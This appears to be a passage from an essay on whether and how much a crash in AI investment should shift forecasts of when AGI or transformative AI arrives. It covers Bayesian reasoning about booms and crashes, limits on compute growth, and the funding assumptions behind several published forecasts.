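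Investors sometimes know things that forecasters do not. Lenders can see a private lab's accounts, and large customers know whether they plan to renew. A crash that began with customers cancelling would be much better evidence of a problem with AI than one that began with a change in government bond yields. But forecasters can also look directly at customers' behaviour and the models' test results, and once they have, they learn less from the share price.

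### Booms count too

The participant who separated the two effects of a crash added that anyone who lengthens their timelines after a crash should also shorten them when AI shares soar. The person who opened the debate disagreed in a later thread, using chess as an analogy. If computers could not play chess, AGI would clearly be far away, but they have played it very well since the 1990s and AGI did not follow. Similarly, a crash could be strong evidence against AGI even if a boom is not strong evidence for it, particularly since investors mostly seemed to be betting on useful office software rather than AGI.

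The arithmetic partly supports both of them. In the example with 100 situations, 60 have no crash, and progress is stalling in only four of those, or about 7%. The average across all 100 is 20%, so if a crash raises the chance of a stall to 40%, the absence of a crash must lower it to about 7%. Forecasters who treat a crash as evidence of a stall should therefore also treat years without a crash as evidence against one.

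But the changes do not have to be equally large. Suppose a crash in any one year is 8% likely if progress is stalling and 3% likely if it is not. A crash would again raise the estimated probability of a stall from 20% to 40%, but a year without one would lower it only to about 19%. Each year of a long boom should therefore have shortened timelines a little, and a forecaster who ignored the boom has no good reason to start following share prices when they fall.

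Forecasters do not seem to have followed the market. In 2025, a good year for AI shares, the date for AGI on the public forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2030 to 2033. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), which tracks individual forecasters, finds that only Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier date that year, but that everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 did so.

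### A forecast should already include a crash

Someone who expects a crash, and expects to lengthen their timelines when it comes, should lengthen them now. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* states the general rule that a forecaster who handles evidence correctly should not be able to predict which way their forecast will change next.

Suppose AI would reach some milestone at the start of 2032 without a crash, and that a crash has a 25% chance of happening and would delay the milestone by two years. The expected delay is a quarter of two years, so the expected date is the middle of 2032. If the crash happens, the date moves to the start of 2034, only 1.5 years later than the forecast, because the forecast already included half a year for the risk of a crash. If something rules the crash out, the expected date moves half a year earlier.

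A sell-off that only makes a crash more likely should change forecasts less than a crash would. If the November 2026 sell-off raised the chance of a crash from 25% to 40%, and a crash would delay transformative AI by two years, forecasts should have moved later by 15% of two years, or less than four months. Forecasters who think a crash would slow progress only slightly, as Mowshowitz does, should hardly have changed their forecasts.

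The same reasoning applies to Todd's estimate that a 50% fall in AI shares could push his own date back by a couple of years. If his forecast had already allowed for a 25% chance of such a fall, a two-year change would be only three quarters of the fall's total effect, which would be about two years and eight months.

These figures are averages, but most published forecasts give medians, the dates by which a milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. A median may move by a different amount. For example, if a crash is unlikely but would cause a very long delay, ruling it out would move the average a lot and the median very little.

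### If fast growth ends around 2030

Spending on AI cannot keep growing at its current pace for long. S&P Global's Melissa Otto expects technology companies' spending on infrastructure to rise by about half in 2027, to $1.2 trillion. At that rate, it would pass $4 trillion in 2030, about a seventh of what the whole world now invests in a year, and would exceed that world total by 2035.

The commenter who estimated training compute for 2031, probably Vladimir Nesov, expects the slowdown to start before then. If the growth of 2022 to 2026 continued, the largest systems for training a single model would draw five gigawatts in 2028. The commenter expects two gigawatts that year and five around 2030, then little growth except what cheaper chips allow.

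Some people conclude that AI is unusually likely to reach a major milestone in the late 2020s, and that a downturn in those years would cause an especially long delay. For example, suppose training compute doubles every year until the end of 2030 and every two years after that. If a milestone is four doublings away at the end of 2026, AI reaches it at the end of 2030. If a crash stops all growth in compute for two of those years, only two doublings happen by the end of 2030. The other two take four more years, so a two-year slump delays the milestone by four years, to the end of 2034.

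This calculation assumes that fast growth ends on a fixed date. But the share of the economy that investors will spend on AI limits the amount of compute, and a slump would only postpone when the industry reaches that limit. In that case, fast growth could resume after the crash and last until 2032, so the delay would be two years. Power companies might also use the pause to connect more sites.

The longer delay becomes more likely if the crash leaves investors less willing to spend. Each doubling they refused to fund would have to wait for cheaper chips, which would take two years instead of one in this example. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect caution even without a crash. The next large increases in compute cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so investors will probably want to see what one increase earns before they pay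 for the next. Bigger projects also take longer to build, so investors will wait longer for that evidence. After a crash, they would probably want more evidence before paying for each increase.

The argument matters less to people who expect AI to take over its own development before 2030. In that case, better methods or large profits from AI could keep progress fast after today's investors had reached the limit of their funding.

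### What published forecasts assume about money

The AI Futures Project has changed its assumptions several times in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared events with AI 2027, a scenario the group had published the year before. Progress on the measures they could check was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, coding would be fully automated in late 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. They then adjusted these dates because they expected growth in training compute and the number of human researchers to slow gradually, not because they expected a crash.

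The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a lab's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group decided that all its forecasts would describe what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that some members had already been assuming this, although the documentation implied that they allowed for non-technical slowdowns. The new condition seems to exclude a funding crash, since a lab without money could not develop AI that fast.

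The condition stated in November was that there would be no "substantial deliberate slowdown". A crash would not be deliberate, so this wording could be read as allowing one. But several of the methods behind the new dates extend recent trends at Anthropic, so they rely on the spending behind those trends continuing.

A crash would still affect one of the group's methods directly. In the August version, part of the forecast comes from the leading lab's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Models were gaining about 15 points a year. If revenue at a given level of capability turned out to be half as high as expected, with the same growth afterwards, reaching any given revenue would take about 4.5 more points, or less than four months of progress. A price war could halve revenue without making the models any worse, so some of this delay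 in the forecast would be mistaken. The group gives more weight to another method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, who have the best forecasting records, a different question, which was when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

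The published question does not require panellists to assume steady investment, so careful ones should have accounted for a possible crash in their dates. The dates are also conditional on agreement before 2100, so multiplying 80% by one-half suggests only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected its data centre capacity to reach the "low double digits" of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, down from threefold a year before that. OpenAI would need outside money to achieve even this slightly slower growth.

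| Forecast | What it predicts | What it assumes about investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027 | No large deliberate slowdown; recent trends continue |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI in 2050, if the panel agrees that it exists before 2100 | No stated condition |
| OpenAI's internal forecast, cited by Epoch AI | Perhaps 12 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 | OpenAI can pay for the expansion |
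| Epoch AI on lead times | Slower growth in compute | Investors become cautious and projects take longer |

How much a crash should change a forecast also depends on the date predicted. If AI can replace human researchers in 2027, a crash that year may come too late to prevent it, because many of the chips are already running and more are on order. For an expert whose median is 2050, a two-year delay is small compared with the 26 years between the early and late dates in the survey. A crash in 2027 should matter most to people who expect AI to reach its milestones in the early 2030s, using compute that companies have not yet bought.

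### Forecasts for a world with less money

None of the forecasts in the table gives a separate date for what happens if there is a crash. The nearest equivalents describe what would happen if labs had less compute for other reasons. For example, Whitfill and colleagues project a four-year delay for one-month tasks if OpenAI's compute grows more slowly after 2028.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies use no more than 15% of their compute for research into more capable AI. They estimate that this cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example of a lab with no cap, this research uses 64% of compute, so the cap would reduce the compute for it by about three-quarters.

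OpenAI would have to cut its research even more deeply to break even, but a crash would differ from the cap. Under the cap, a lab would keep all its chips and could earn more by using them to serve customers. In a crash, it might lose chips, customers and staff together. On the other hand, the cap would apply to every lab, whereas Google could keep more of its research going in a crash if only the independent labs ran short of money.

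The AI Futures Project could probably forecast the effects of a crash with its existing tools. Since August, its model has simulated the leading lab's training runs to estimate the effect of policies that reduce compute. A user could instead enter a two-year fall in compute caused by a lack of money. The result would reflect only the lost resources, because the model would not account for whether the crash had revealed a problem with AI.

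Bets and prediction questions usually cover only one part of the problem. Remmelt's bet with Abramovitch, $5,000 against $25,000, was fair if the chance of a crash was one in six. But the bet counted only a huge fall in sales as a crash, and neither of them had to estimate how such a fall would affect timelines. Forecasters answering the Metaculus question about AGI predict a date, but the question doesn't mention a crash.

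It would be more useful to ask the same forecasters when they expect a milestone if AI spending halves for a year, and when they expect it if spending does not. The difference between the two dates would reflect both the lost money and what the crash revealed about AI. To separate these effects, forecasters could also give a date for a crash whose cause obviously had nothing to do with AI's promise, such as an earthquake in Taiwan that stopped chip deliveries. If that crash added one year to the forecast and a crash that followed cancelled customer contracts added four, most of the extra three years would reflect a lower opinion of AI.
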